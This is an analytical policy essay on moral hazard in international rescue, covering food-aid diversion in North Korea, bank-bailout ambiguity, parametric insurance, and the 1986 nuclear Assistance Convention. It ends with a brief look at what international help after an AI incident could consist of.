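North Korea asked for foreign help in 1995, after floods had worsened an already severe food shortage. In *Famine in North Korea* (2007), Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimate that between 600,000 and 1 million people died. At its height, foreign aid helped feed about a third of the population.

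The North Korean government made food aid very hard to check. WFP staff had to arrange visits in advance, worked for years without Korean-speaking foreign colleagues, and never received a full list of the institutions that got the food. WFP refused to send food to the dozens of counties its staff couldn't enter, but supervised visits to the open counties didn't prove much about who received the food.

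Haggard and Noland think officials and soldiers may have diverted around 30% of the aid, though estimates range widely. Much of the diverted grain ended up in markets, where it lowered prices for everyone who had to buy food. Diversion therefore didn't always take food from hungry people, but it hurt those too poor to buy any.

They also found that North Korea's government imported less food commercially as aid increased. In 1999 it bought less than 200,000 tonnes of grain, but it also bought about 40 fighter jets and eight military helicopters from Kazakhstan. The country's exports had collapsed and few foreigners would lend to it, so it might have bought less grain even without aid. But the jet purchase shows that the government had some foreign currency that it chose not to spend on food.

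MSF left in 1998, and Oxfam, Action Against Hunger and CARE had followed by the end of 2000. They couldn't verify that aid was reaching the neediest people, and MSF feared that it was supporting a system that fed the loyal first. The UN agencies stayed because they believed that enough food was getting through to save lives, and that continued negotiation would slowly improve access. Surveys found that the share of children who were dangerously thin fell from 16% in 1998 to 9% in 2002. The two surveys used different methods and harvests had also recovered, so aid can't explain the whole decline, but it very likely contributed.

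The United States and South Korea had a further reason to continue giving food, because it helped bring North Korea into the negotiations they wanted.

### Relief for the leader's birthplace

A government can also influence aid before it leaves the donor. *Home Bias in Humanitarian Aid* (Bommer, Dreher and Perez-Alvarez, 2019) studied US relief after 6,228 sudden disasters in 50 countries between 1964 and 2017. When the United States gave aid, it gave about 45% to 85% more if the disaster had struck the region where the recipient country's leader was born. But there was no reliable difference in how often it gave any aid.

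This probably reflects how the United States made its decisions. Ambassadors released small first grants quickly, but officials based further aid on damage assessments in which the local government usually took part. Leaders could therefore exaggerate the damage in their home region or play it down elsewhere. They may also have simply made sure that the assessments included every ruined house in their own region.

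A disaster covering half the country is more likely to include the leader's birthplace and also needs more aid, so the size of the disaster could explain the extra money. To test for such problems, the researchers looked at regions where the previous or next leader was born. If the size of the disasters or the wealth of these regions explained the result, they should have received extra money too, but they didn't. A stricter test compared disasters in the same areas under different leaders. The estimated difference was 156%, but only 14 countries had suitable disasters, and the result was significant only at the 10% level.

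The bias was stronger in countries with weaker bureaucracies. On a scale of bureaucratic quality from 0 (worst) to 4, the estimates imply that a leader's home region received about four times as much aid as other regions at a score of 0, twice as much at 1, and 18% more at 2. They also imply that it received less than other regions at 3, which is implausible, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The general pattern makes sense, though, since a president can more easily inflate a damage report if the civil servants who write it depend on him for their jobs.

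Bommer and colleagues found no sign that the United States was rewarding friendly governments. The bias toward leaders' home regions was no greater in countries that traded more with the United States or voted with it at the UN. The bias also didn't grow before elections, so leaders may have favoured their home regions out of affection rather than to win votes. The study didn't track the money after it reached the country, so it can't show whether the extra aid stayed in the leader's region.

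### Does suspending aid work?

Suspending food aid worked in Ethiopia, at least in part, because the government accepted changes that took food distribution out of local officials' hands. But suspension also takes food from the hungry. Suppose donors send food worth $100 million a month and officials steal $20 million of it. If the donors stop everything, the officials lose $20 million and the hungry lose $80 million. If the donors instead find a way to prevent the theft, the officials still lose $20 million, but the hungry gain it. An official who cares only about what he can steal loses the same amount either way, so withholding the other $80 million puts no extra pressure on him.

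Suspending aid therefore works only if the government also values the food that does reach people. It may care about them, fear unrest, or want to avoid resuming food purchases that the aid replaced. A government indifferent to famine has little reason to give in, so the threat of suspension is least effective against the governments donors most need to influence.

The best argument for suspending aid is that donors often need the government's permission to deliver food honestly, and stopping aid may be the only way to get that permission. US officials also worried that uncontrolled theft would turn Americans against foreign aid, which would hurt far more people than one suspension.

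Even so, suspending aid does serious harm to the hungry. Suppose officials steal 20% of the food, a six-month suspension ends the theft completely, and donors don't make up the missed deliveries. The hungry lose 80% of six months' food, or 4.8 months' worth. Afterwards they gain 0.2 months' worth every month, so the survivors need two years to get back what they lost. In Ethiopia, those two years would have run until November 2025, by which time the United States had dismantled USAID and WFP was short of money for its Ethiopian operations.

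Suspensions are also hard to sustain, for the same reason that donors' threats to withhold help lack credibility. Ethiopia's government complained that the suspension "punishes millions", as TRT Afrika's *Ethiopia* (2023) reports. This was true whatever its officials had done, and the argument grew stronger with every month of hunger. USAID held out longer than Buchanan might have expected, but it resumed aid before WFP had finished registering everyone. WFP was still planning a second round in May 2025.

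Donors can reduce the harm by stopping only the deliveries handled by those suspected of diversion, much as WFP kept its nutrition programmes running. They can also arrange for independent monitors before a crisis, when there is time to hire them. In North Korea, Haggard and Noland favoured sending barley and millet, which the elite didn't want to eat, and landing food at ports near the hungriest regions. These two measures make grain less attractive to steal and easier to get to the people who need it, though they would not stop a government from cutting its own food purchases.

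## Should rescuers commit to rules in advance or keep recipients uncertain?

Governments rarely believe donors who threaten to refuse all help, but a firm promise of help may make governments careless. Some rescuers try to avoid both problems by refusing to say in advance whether they will help, which central bankers call constructive ambiguity. Others adopt a precommitted rule by publishing conditions that fix who gets help, when and on what terms.

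Most of the theory comes from banking. A central bank acts as lender of last resort when it lends to a bank that can't borrow elsewhere. Like a disaster donor, it faces the Samaritan's dilemma.

### The case for ambiguity

The nineteenth-century economist Walter Bagehot wanted the lender of last resort to announce its policy. Giannini (1999), in *The IMF and the Lender-of-Last-Resort Function*, sums up his advice as letting the bad bank fail, then lending freely to any other bank that could offer good collateral and pay a penalty rate. Central banks now more often rescue individual banks, and they usually don't say beforehand which ones. They hope a bank that can't count on a rescue will keep more money in reserve.

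The same reasoning applies to the state that could spend 6 to cut its chance of losing 100 from 10% to 2%. It still invests if it sees only a 40% chance that half its loss will be covered. The chance of a disaster in which nobody helps is then 60% of 2%, or 1.2%. If help is certain, that chance is zero, but the state doesn't invest and disasters are five times as likely.

Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, weighed the costs and benefits of rescuing a failing bank. If a central bank can commit to a policy in advance, it should always rescue a bank whose collapse would do too much damage to others. For other banks, it should set a condition based on their uninsured debt (debt that deposit insurance doesn't cover) and follow a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed odds whether to rescue each bank that meets the condition.

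The right condition for a rescue depends on who is likely to be careless. A rescue repays uninsured lenders as if they had been insured, so in the model the central bank should usually help banks that owe them little. But if those lenders would otherwise monitor the bank closely, the central bank may do better to help only banks that owe them a lot. In either case, a well-chosen mixed strategy is better than never rescuing any bank.

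Ambiguity restrains banks only if they think a rescue is fairly unlikely, and they can estimate the odds from past cases. Freixas cites a sample of 104 failing banks, of which the authorities rescued 73. A banker who knew that record could expect a rescue about 70% of the time. In the flood example, a 70% chance of half cover is worth 35% cover, which is still enough to stop the state from investing.

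### Why a coin toss needs commitment

A rescuer that can't commit itself in advance will follow a mixed strategy, helping at random, only if it is indifferent between helping and not helping. Suppose a donor plans to toss a coin after each flood and send aid only if it lands heads. The coin lands tails, but thousands of people are homeless and the donor would much rather help them, so it finds a reason to toss again. The government foresees this and treats the aid as certain.

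*A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* (Eijffinger and Nijskens, 2012) models a bank that decides, over two periods, how much of its owners' capital and how much cash to hold, and a regulator that decides how likely it is to lend if depositors suddenly withdraw their money. A promise never to lend isn't credible because a bank failure costs society too much, while always lending makes the bank careless. If the regulator can commit to a mixed strategy, lending with a set probability, the bank holds more capital and cash than the law requires, unless they are too expensive.

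The model rests on the assumption that the regulator can commit. Eijffinger and Nijskens suggest that a legal mandate, accountability and a reputation for keeping its word would make commitment possible. Even with commitment, a regulator that worries more about bank failures rescues banks more often. Disaster donors worry a great deal about the people they might leave without help, so they are likely to leave recipients in little doubt that help will come.

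Giannini, an official at the Bank of Italy, added that a rescuer that keeps recipients uncertain needs money, good information, independence from politicians and the power to punish. If a central bank couldn't impose losses on a careless bank's managers and shareholders, he wrote, constructive ambiguity would be "a rhetorical fiction". International organisations usually lack these advantages. Powerful governments want to control emergencies themselves, much of the information comes from the country asking for help, and no outsider can dismiss that country's finance minister or put it through bankruptcy.

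Ambiguity is also less believable when a crisis can spread. Huang and Goodhart (1999), in *A Model of the Lender of Last Resort*, found that a central bank worried mainly about contagion is too eager to rescue banks, and only slightly less eager if it also worries about moral hazard. A country threatened by its neighbour's epidemic would be in much the same position.

### When rescuers are uncertain too

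A rescuer that doesn't understand what is happening may hesitate even if it hadn't planned to. Nosal and Ordoñez argue in *Uncertainty as Commitment* (2013) that this hesitation can restrain banks even if the government can't commit to anything. When the first bank gets into trouble, the government doesn't know whether other banks are in trouble too. Public money would be wasted if a healthy bank could take over the failing one, but only the government can help if every bank is in trouble.

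A government that thinks the first bank's problem is probably isolated waits to see whether other banks get into trouble, and the first bank fails. Since no bank wants to be first, each borrows a little less than its rivals. In the simplest version of the model, this competition eliminates all excessive borrowing, just as a credible promise never to rescue anyone would. Banks hold back less if luck also affects which one fails first.

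The government's hesitation over Lehman Brothers in 2008 fits this account. But uncertainty can also make a government rescue a bank sooner. In 1984 American officials bailed out Continental Illinois, partly because they inferred from sparse figures that its collapse might threaten more than 2,000 other banks. A related problem in the model is that no rival can easily take over a very large bank. The government has to rescue such a bank, so the bank borrows recklessly, and smaller banks can take almost as much risk without being the first to fail.

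This restraint probably doesn't extend far beyond finance. A heavily indebted government may well try to look safer than its neighbours, but it can't control whether the next hurricane hits it before them. Waiting for more information after an earthquake would also leave people trapped under the rubble.

According to *The Role of Liquidity Standards in Optimal Lending of Last Resort Policies* (Santos and Suarez, 2013), better information can make a rescuer tougher or more generous. Suppose that letting a bank fail saves 10 but costs everyone else 20 if the failure spreads. If the chance of that is 20%, the expected harm is 4, so a rescuer that can't tell whether the failure will spread refuses to help. A rescuer that can find out in time helps in the 20% of cases where it would spread, which gives the bank less reason to be careful. If the chance is 80%, the expected harm is 16, so the uninformed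 rescuer always helps. The informed one helps only 80% of the time, which gives the bank more reason to be careful.

### How a promise can encourage care

The opposing view is that a clear promise can make people more careful if it covers only bad luck. Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999), in *Bank Bailouts*, argue that a central bank should commit to rescuing banks after certain events outside the banks' control, such as a severe recession. This makes a bank more valuable to its owners, who then have more to lose by taking risks. In their model, this "value effect" outweighs moral hazard.

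For example, suppose a bank is worth 100 to its owners if it survives. Lending carefully costs 8 and cuts the chance that bad loans will ruin the bank from 20% to 10%, so it is worth 10. If there is also a 30% chance that a foreign crisis will ruin the bank however carefully it lends, care makes a difference only in the other 70% of cases. It is then worth 7, which is less than it costs, so the owners don't lend carefully. If the central bank promises to rescue them from foreign crises but not from their own bad loans, care is worth 10 again. If it promises to rescue them from everything, care is worth nothing.

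*Bankenrettung, „constructive ambiguity“ und moralisches Risiko* (Vollmer and Diemer, 2011) used a later version of this model to compare policies. A rule that depended on a verifiable event did better than ambiguity, always rescuing or never rescuing. Since the two studies share a model, they are not independent evidence. Both also assume that an outside observer can tell bad luck from bad management, which is often hard in practice. When a river floods a town, for example, heavy rain and poor levee maintenance may both have contributed.

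Ambiguity can also do harm when people disagree about what the rescuer will do. Vinogradov (2010), in *Destructive Effects of Constructive Ambiguity in Risky Times*, considers depositors who can invest in a risky project only through a bank. Suppose the project turns 100 into 140 with a 60% chance and into 60 otherwise, for an average of 108, while a safe investment always returns 105. If the project fails, the regulator may rescue the bank, repaying depositors in full and making the bankers cover the shortfall. Or it may close the bank, leaving depositors to share what is left while the bankers lose almost nothing more.

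| What people expect if the project fails | Least that depositors will accept | Most that bankers will promise |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone expects a rescue | 105 | 108 |
| Everyone expects closure | 135 | almost 140 |
| Depositors expect closure, bankers expect a rescue | 135 | 108 |

Depositors who expect closure want 135 if the project succeeds, because they would get only 60 if it failed. The project goes ahead if everyone expects the same outcome, whatever it is. If each side expects the outcome worse for itself, they can't agree on a deal, and the money goes into the safe investment.

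Vinogradov proposes tying rescues to public economic indicators so that everyone has the same expectations. His model leaves out moral hazard, so it can't show whether the harm from ambiguity is greater than the benefit. But it suggests that ambiguity does more harm in risky times, when differing expectations are more likely to stop good investments.

Acting on public indicators is also less likely to cause alarm. When a regulator acts on private information, it may frighten people, because they infer that it knows something bad. White and Walther studied "bail-ins", in which a failing bank's creditors bear some of its losses. They found that this problem prevents regulators with wide discretion from carrying out the best policy, and that rules requiring tough action after bad public news improve outcomes.

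Discretion also leaves room for favouritism, as American hurricane relief shows. Favouritism is unfair and also weakens incentives to prepare. If donors help half of all flooded states but always help their allies, the allies have little reason to build levees. Other states may conclude that they would gain more from winning a powerful ally than from building levees.

### An experiment with flood insurance

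*An experimental study of charity hazard* (2021) tested whether uncertainty about government help makes people more willing to insure themselves. Robinson, Botzen and Zhou had 200 students in Amsterdam earn 60,000 units of an experimental currency in a quiz, then offered them insurance against a flood that could take some or all of it. The chance of a flood ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, with likelier floods causing smaller losses, and the price of insurance ranged from half the fair price to four times it.

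Some students knew the government would pay nothing. For the others, compensation was certain, risky or ambiguous if they had no insurance. In the ambiguous version, one political commentator was sure the government would pay for all the damage, another believed it would pay nothing, and the students didn't know whom to trust.

The table compares how often students bought insurance under each scheme with how often they bought it with no compensation. The simple averages weight the 12 combinations of flood risk and price equally. The adjusted figures also account for differences between students.

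| Government compensation | Simple average | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Half the damage, for certain | down 12 points | down 9 to 10 points |
| All the damage, with a known 1 in 2 chance | down 14 points | down 9 to 10 points |
| All or nothing, with unknown odds | down 7 points | down 2 to 3 points |

Ambiguous compensation may have reduced insurance purchases a little, but the effect was not statistically significant. The result was clearer among students who faced both known and unknown odds, who were 8 percentage points less likely to buy insurance when they knew the odds. The difference was greater among students who disliked ambiguity in a separate set of bets.

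A survey of homeowners supports the same conclusion. In *Uncertainty of Governmental Relief and the Crowding out of Insurance*, Raschky, Schwarze and colleagues (2010) compared Austria, where the government reliably covers part of flood damage, with Germany, where politicians decide on relief after each flood and may cover all of the damage. As Robinson and colleagues report, expected relief crowded out more insurance in Austria, although differences in flood risk could explain part of the gap.

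Students playing for small sums may not behave like homeowners, let alone finance ministers. Robinson and colleagues paid only 49 students according to their choices, and 48 of them could earn at most €60 from those choices. The experiment also measured choices about insurance rather than prevention.

A bigger problem for policy is that recipients may not stay uncertain. Robinson and colleagues note that people who have been through several floods can estimate their chance of compensation. American farmers, for example, came to count on disaster payments that nobody had promised them. A donor can keep governments uncertain only if it sometimes refuses to help.

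### Checking before the emergency

Prequalification is a check, made before any emergency, that a state meets the standards that entitle it to help. It makes refusal easier for donors because denying a certificate to a state with poor building codes causes no immediate harm, while refusing to send surgeons after an earthquake does.

*A New Country Insurance Facility* (2005) proposed setting rules in advance for lending in financial crises. Eligible countries would get automatic access to a credit line at a preset interest rate. The eligibility criteria would be easy to verify and would focus on whether a country could sustain its debts, including how soon they fell due and in which currencies.

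The IMF introduced its Flexible Credit Line on similar principles after the 2008 global financial crisis. A country with strong policies qualifies in advance and can then borrow when it needs to, without agreeing to new policy conditions. Colombia, Mexico and Poland joined within months, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Morocco used a related IMF scheme with a lower entry standard. All four kept renewing, but no other country joined until Chile and Peru did in 2020.

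It isn't clear why so few countries use these credit lines. The Center for Global Development rejects four common explanations: strict criteria, a shortage of IMF money, high costs and the stigma of dealing with the IMF. A country might worry that if it later lost its eligibility, investors could take that as a warning and cause the crisis it had insured against. That risk would give the IMF a reason to let a weakening country keep its credit line.

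The members' good policies are weak evidence that prequalification encourages care, because countries needed good policies to get in.

Prequalification also works only if unqualified states can expect much less help. In the flood example, suppose donors cover half the loss of a state that has spent the 6 on prevention, and a share *u* of the loss if it hasn't. The state's average cost is 7 if it qualifies and 10 × (1 − *u*) if it doesn't, so it invests only if *u* is below 30%. Even if donors covered everything for qualified states, the limit would rise only to 40%. Donors can't make up for helping unqualified states too much by giving more to qualified ones, because well-prepared states seldom need help.

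### Paying on a measurement

A parametric trigger is a measured event, such as wind speed reaching a set level, that releases a payment without any assessment of losses. Regional risk pools in the Caribbean and Africa sell governments insurance that uses these triggers. Skipping the assessment speeds up payment and means governments can't get more by exaggerating their losses. It also prevents donors from favouring their allies when they apply the trigger.

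Parametric cover also preserves the incentive to prevent damage. Suppose a river has a 10% chance of rising above a certain mark, and if it does, insurance pays the state 50 regardless of the damage to the town. Without a levee, the state loses 10 on average and receives 5, for a net cost of 5. If it spends 6 on a levee, its average loss falls to 2 and it still receives 5, so its net cost, including the levee, is 3. The state therefore builds the levee, which it wouldn't do if donors instead covered half of its actual losses.

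A payout triggered by a measurement may not match the damage, a problem insurers call basis risk. Jamaica had a $150 million catastrophe bond that would pay the government from investors' money if a hurricane's air pressure fell low enough near the island. Hurricane Beryl did serious damage in July 2024, but its pressure didn't fall far enough, so the bond paid nothing. The much stronger Hurricane Melissa triggered the full payout in October 2025.

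Beryl arguably exposed a gap in the cover rather than a mistake, since a bond that paid out after weaker storms would have cost more. The failure in Malawi in 2016 was clearer. Drought left more than 6 million people short of food, but the African pool's computer model assumed that farmers were growing slow-ripening maize, when many had switched to a faster-growing kind that needed rain at different times. The model therefore badly underestimated the damage, and at first Malawi got nothing. The pool later corrected the assumption and paid about $8 million, months after the government had declared a disaster.

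Correcting the model was right, but it also brought back discretion. If a pool corrects errors only when they leave victims without money, governments will learn that they can negotiate after a disaster. A better approach is to set aside a small reserve for such cases and let independent experts decide when to use it.

### Which emergencies suit which approach

Parametric insurance suits storms, earthquakes and droughts because instruments can measure them and governments can't cause them. It should cover only the initial costs, because even a full payout may be small compared with the damage. It also doesn't stop a government from misusing the money.

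Prequalification suits emergencies that depend heavily on a government's own conduct, if outsiders can check that conduct beforehand. Debt crises are the best example. Prequalification could also work for industrial accidents, since inspectors can examine safety equipment long before an accident happens.

Rescuers should promise to help contain any emergency that could spread across borders, even if the affected state hasn't qualified for assistance. They couldn't credibly refuse, and containment alone does little to discourage states from preventing emergencies.

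Ambiguity is most useful for help that a rescuer could bear to refuse, such as money for rebuilding after a moderate flood or a loan to a country whose default would hurt few others. It is a poor choice for lifesaving aid, because donors will nearly always send rescue teams after an earthquake, and pretending they might not may only make a government slower to ask for them.

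## Who pays and who is liable under the 1986 nuclear Assistance Convention?

The 1986 Assistance Convention is the main treaty on helping a country after a nuclear accident, and it could also be a model for help after AI incidents.

Governments worked on an agreement like the Assistance Convention in the 1960s but gave up on it. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, the IAEA had only voluntary guidelines on how countries should help each other. The lawyer Berthold Moser writes in *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) that there was little foreign help because nobody had arranged it in advance. Governments then negotiated the convention in four months, along with a treaty that requires them to report accidents that could affect other countries.

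The Assistance Convention had 72 parties at the end of 1996, according to IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and Convention on Assistance* (1997). Overheid.nl's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, now lists 127 states and four international organisations as parties. The treaty covers "radiological emergencies" as well as nuclear accidents but doesn't define them, and Moser thinks it is unclear whether they include harm from nuclear weapons.

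### What states have agreed to do

Under Article 2 of the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state can ask for help whether or not the accident began on its territory. It can ask other members directly or go through the IAEA, and it should say what kind of help it needs if it knows. A state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and reply with its terms, but it doesn't have to send anything.

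A government with a badly run reactor therefore has no right to a rescue. It may still expect one, because radiation can cross borders and its neighbours would also protect themselves by helping.

Members must also tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could lend and on what terms, "especially financial". In principle, this lets them settle the price of help before an accident.

Under Article 3, the requesting state directs the work overall unless the two sides agree otherwise. The assisting party chooses someone to supervise its own people and equipment. Foreign engineers who think the requesting state's plan is dangerous can object, and their own government can ask to end the mission under Article 11, but the engineers can't take over the plant. This probably makes it easier for a proud government to accept help, but it also means that helpers can't insist on safer practices as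 they work.

Under Article 6, both sides must protect confidential information and use it only for the assistance. The assisting party must also try to coordinate with the requesting state before telling the public about its help. These rules may persuade a secretive government to let foreigners in. But if a visiting engineer learns from confidential records that the plant's operator skipped inspections for years, she can't use that knowledge to warn another country whose plants have the same operator.

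### Free help or a bill?

Article 7 allows an assisting party to help for free or to ask for its costs back. When it considers free help, it must take into account:

- the nature of the accident
- where the accident began
- the needs of developing countries
- the particular needs of countries without nuclear facilities
- any other relevant factors.

The text says only that a state "may" help for free, which is weaker than Moser's reading that free help is the basic principle and reimbursement the exception. The United States has declared that reimbursement is among its terms for assistance unless it explicitly says otherwise or waives the cost. Egypt, by contrast, has declared that it reads Article 7 as requiring special attention to developing countries.

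The factors can conflict. If a reactor fails in a poor country, the accident's place of origin is a reason to charge for help, but the country's poverty is a reason not to. The Convention doesn't rank the factors, and "any other relevant factors" could include almost anything. A government could therefore help an ally for free and bill an opponent for identical help without clearly breaking the rules.

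Considering where the accident began when deciding whether to charge for help is a sensible way to limit moral hazard. The country where the reactor stood had control over how it was run, so the prospect of a bill gives that country a reason to run its reactors safely. A neighbour that suffers fallout had no such control, so free help can't have made it careless about the reactor.

The state in the earlier example can spend 6 to cut its chance of losing 100 from 10% to 2%. Suppose foreign help costs 10 to provide and reduces the state's loss by 30. If the help is free, an accident costs the state 70, so prevention saves it 5.6 on average and it doesn't invest. If the state must pay for the help, an accident costs it 80, so prevention saves 6.4 on average and it does invest.

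But the state has to believe that it will be billed. Article 7 also lets an assisting party waive or postpone payment at any time. The Convention requires the party to consider the needs of developing countries when making this decision, but not where the accident began. If the state in the example thinks there is more than an even chance of a waiver, it stops investing. A waiver is quite likely in practice, since few governments would want to demand money from a country that had just evacuated a city.

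Another problem is that the country where an accident originates may not be at fault. In June 2026 the head of the IAEA said that its experts were on standby to travel to the Middle East in case of a nuclear accident, and that an attack on any nuclear facility was unacceptable (IAEA, 2026). If a missile hit a well-run reactor, the accident would begin in a country that had done nothing wrong. The assisting party could take this into account under "the nature of the accident", but nothing requires it to.

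Charging for help discourages states from asking for more than they need, but it may also stop them from asking for help that mainly benefits others. Suppose the help costs 10 and saves the state where the accident happens only 8, but saves its neighbours 20. If the state has to pay, it won't ask. The neighbours should offer this help for free, and they needn't worry much about moral hazard, because even with the help an accident would cost the state 92, and prevention would save it about 7.4.

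### Who is liable if helpers cause harm?

Helpers can cause harm too. A crane may fall on a house, or a truck may hit a pedestrian. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, Article 10(2) requires the requesting state to:

1. refrain from suing the assisting party, or anyone acting for it, over deaths, injuries or damage on its territory in the course of the help
2. deal with claims that other people bring against them
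3. hold them harmless, which means covering what those claims would cost them
4. compensate them for deaths and injuries among their staff, and for lost or damaged equipment, apart from supplies meant to be used up.

The Convention's liability protections don't cover harm caused by an individual's wilful misconduct. Article 8 separately gives foreign helpers immunity from arrest and lawsuits over their work.

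The protection from liability is meant to get help moving quickly. A government's lawyers might well object to lending a crane if they thought it could lead to years of litigation abroad. But the protection creates its own moral hazard, because helpers don't pay for the damage they cause. By default, it covers even gross negligence, which is extreme carelessness without intent to do harm.

The Convention allows states to opt out of Article 10(2) completely, or only in cases of gross negligence. The declarations listed by Overheid.nl show that about a quarter of the member states have done one or the other:

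| Position on Article 10(2) | States |
|---|---|
| Rejected entirely (24) | Algeria, Argentina, Bolivia, Cambodia, Canada, Colombia, El Salvador, France, India, Iran, Ireland, Israel, Monaco, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Spain, Sri Lanka, Syria, Thailand, Türkiye |
| Limited in cases of gross negligence (8) | Austria, China, Denmark, Finland, Iraq, Italy, Pakistan, Sweden |
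| Rejected only towards states that have opted out, and to the same extent (1) | United States |

The other 94 states have made no such declaration. Iraq and Sweden used their own wording. Sweden reserves the right to recover its payouts from a helper who caused damage intentionally or through gross negligence.

Canada, France, India and South Korea all have large nuclear industries, so the protection is missing in some of the places where helpers might need it most. Twenty of the 24 states that reject Article 10(2) also reject helpers' immunity from civil lawsuits under Article 8. A foreign team in one of those 20 countries would need a separate agreement before it started work, or it would risk being sued in the local courts.

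Article 10 has a badly worded exception, which says that a requesting state needn't apply these rules "to its nationals or permanent residents". This probably refers to local people who work for the assisting party, since Article 8 has a similar exception for immunities. If it referred to local victims, the protection would be worth very little, because most people a foreign truck might hit are locals.

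### An invented request

Suppose a reactor leaks and the government asks another country for a radiation monitoring team. The team's pay, travel and supplies cost $450,000. During the work it wrecks a survey vehicle worth $300,000, one of its experts suffers an injury that costs $200,000, and its driver carelessly hits a pedestrian, who is owed $150,000. This is who pays if the two governments have made no other agreement on liability:

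| | Free help | Reimbursed help | Free help, but the requesting state has rejected Article 10(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, travel and supplies: $450,000 | Assisting party | Requesting state | Assisting party |
| Wrecked vehicle: $300,000 | Requesting state | Requesting state | Assisting party |
| Injured expert: $200,000 | Requesting state | Requesting state | Assisting party |
| Injured pedestrian: $150,000 | Requesting state | Requesting state | Depends on local law |

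Even "free" help costs the requesting state $650,000 of the $1.1 million total here. If that state has rejected Article 10(2), the assisting party bears at least $950,000 and perhaps all of it.

If the driver was drunk, a court might find him grossly negligent. A requesting state that accepts Article 10(2) in full would still have to cover the pedestrian's claim, but China or Finland would not. If he hit the pedestrian on purpose, no requesting state would have to protect him.

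It may be hard to force a state to pay if it refuses. Under Article 13, either side can take an unresolved dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, but many members, including China, France, India, Russia and the United States, have rejected this procedure.

### How states use the Convention

Much of the help goes through the IAEA's Response and Assistance Network, or RANET. States have a duty to list what they could lend, and they can meet it by registering those resources with RANET, according to IAEA's *Response and Assistance Network*.

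Recent activity has involved more reporting and practice than actual assistance. States reported about 35 events to the IAEA's emergency information system between July 2024 and June 2025, according to IAEA (2025), but these reports were not requests for help. The IAEA also mentions recent requests for equipment through RANET, which have led it and several members to start revising the templates for assistance plans.

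The biggest test in that period was an exercise in June 2025, when Romania spent 36 hours responding to a simulated severe accident at its Cernavodă nuclear power plant. It made a mock request for help, and teams from Bulgaria, Canada, France, Israel, Lithuania, Moldova, Sweden and the United States practised measuring radiation in the field.

In a real accident there, Romania probably wouldn't have owed the Canadian, French and Israeli teams the protection it would have owed the Bulgarians and Lithuanians. Romania accepts Article 10(2) in full, but Canada, France and Israel reject it, and opt-outs from treaties normally work in both directions. The assistance plans would be a good place to settle this in advance. Exercises can test whether teams find the right village and send back usable readings, but they can't test whether a government will pay a large bill.

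The IAEA has also lent Moldova eight radiation monitoring stations. Moldova has no nuclear power plants but lies between Romania and Ukraine, which both have them. This help carries almost no moral hazard, because Moldova can't affect the safety of its neighbours' reactors.

Politics has affected the Convention too, at least in states' formal statements. Saudi Arabia has declared that it need not help foreign teams cross its territory unless it has diplomatic relations with the countries involved. Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Syria all stated that joining did not mean recognising Israel, and Israel replied to Iraq and Saudi Arabia that it would treat them the same way. A dispute like this could keep the nearest team from reaching an accident.

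### What the Convention leaves to other rules

The Convention probably creates little moral hazard, mainly because a state that has a nuclear accident bears huge losses whoever pays the helpers. Suppose an accident would cost the state $10 billion and prevention cuts the risk by eight percentage points. Prevention is then worth $800 million on average. If the state also had to pay the $1.1 million in the invented request, prevention would be worth only $88,000 more. Free help would seriously weaken the incentive to prevent accidents only if it averted a large share of the damage, as in the earlier example where it saved the state 30 out of 100.

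For the same reason, charging for assistance does little to make governments more careful. Moser blamed Chernobyl partly on a reactor design so risky that hardly any other country would have allowed it. The Assistance Convention does not require a state to replace such a reactor, and it does not give helpers the right to demand a replacement.

That task falls mostly to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994. Its preamble, reprinted in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), places responsibility for safety on the state with jurisdiction over the plant. By April 2026 it had 97 states and one regional organisation as members, according to the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (2026). Each member reports on its own safety work, and the others review the report at regular meetings.

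The Convention on Nuclear Safety sets no penalties for poor results in its safety reviews. Lawyers call it an "incentive convention" because it relies on members' shared interest in safety. In 2005 the members concluded that everyone at the meeting was complying, which is weak evidence because they were judging themselves and each other. The convention covers only civil nuclear power plants on land. If a hospital lost a radioactive source and caused a radiological emergency, its government could ask for help under the Assistance Convention, even though the safety reviews would not have covered the hospital.

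The two treaties aren't linked, so a state can ignore its reviewers and still ask for help. Assisting parties could create a link by announcing that they will help for free if a state has acted on its reviewers' advice, and charge if it hasn't. In the example where help costs 10 and saves 30, the state would face an average cost of 7.4 if it invested in prevention and 8 if it didn't. The threat to charge is more believable than a threat to refuse help, because the assisting party can send its engineers immediately and argue about money later.

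A bigger gap is that the Assistance Convention doesn't make a country whose reactor contaminates another country pay for the help that country requests. If the contaminated country asks a third country for help and the third country charges for it, the contaminated country must pay because it made the request.

The second country would have to rely on separate liability treaties. These make the plant's operator pay for nuclear damage regardless of fault and require it to carry insurance, but they allow limits on how much it pays. Many countries haven't joined them. In mid-2025 the main worldwide treaty, the 1963 Vienna Convention, had 47 parties, and the stronger 1997 version had 17. Where no such treaty applies, or the damage exceeds the limit, the country with the reactor may avoid paying for much of the damage to its neighbours, which gives it less reason to prevent accidents.

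## Is moral hazard a serious worry for catastrophic AI incidents?

International help after an AI incident probably wouldn't make governments much more careless. The bigger worry is that it would spare AI companies part of the cost of the damage they do. A nuclear plant stands in the country that regulates it, but an AI system built in one country can do harm in another. The state that asks for help may have had no say in how carefully the system was built or tested.

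### What help could consist of

A state in trouble could ask for several kinds of help:

- incident responders, who disconnect affected machines and get services running again
- technical analysis, to find out what the AI system did and whether copies of it are still running
- defensive use of strong AI models, for example to search a government's software for the flaw that the system exploited
- computing capacity, such as borrowed servers that keep hospital records available
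- software repair
- money.

Responders, analysts and defensive models mostly provide containment aid, which stops an emergency from spreading. Money is recovery aid, which repairs the damage afterwards. Software repair and borrowed servers can serve either purpose.

The developer will often have to help, because it holds the records of what its system did, but it also has a reason to play down the harm.

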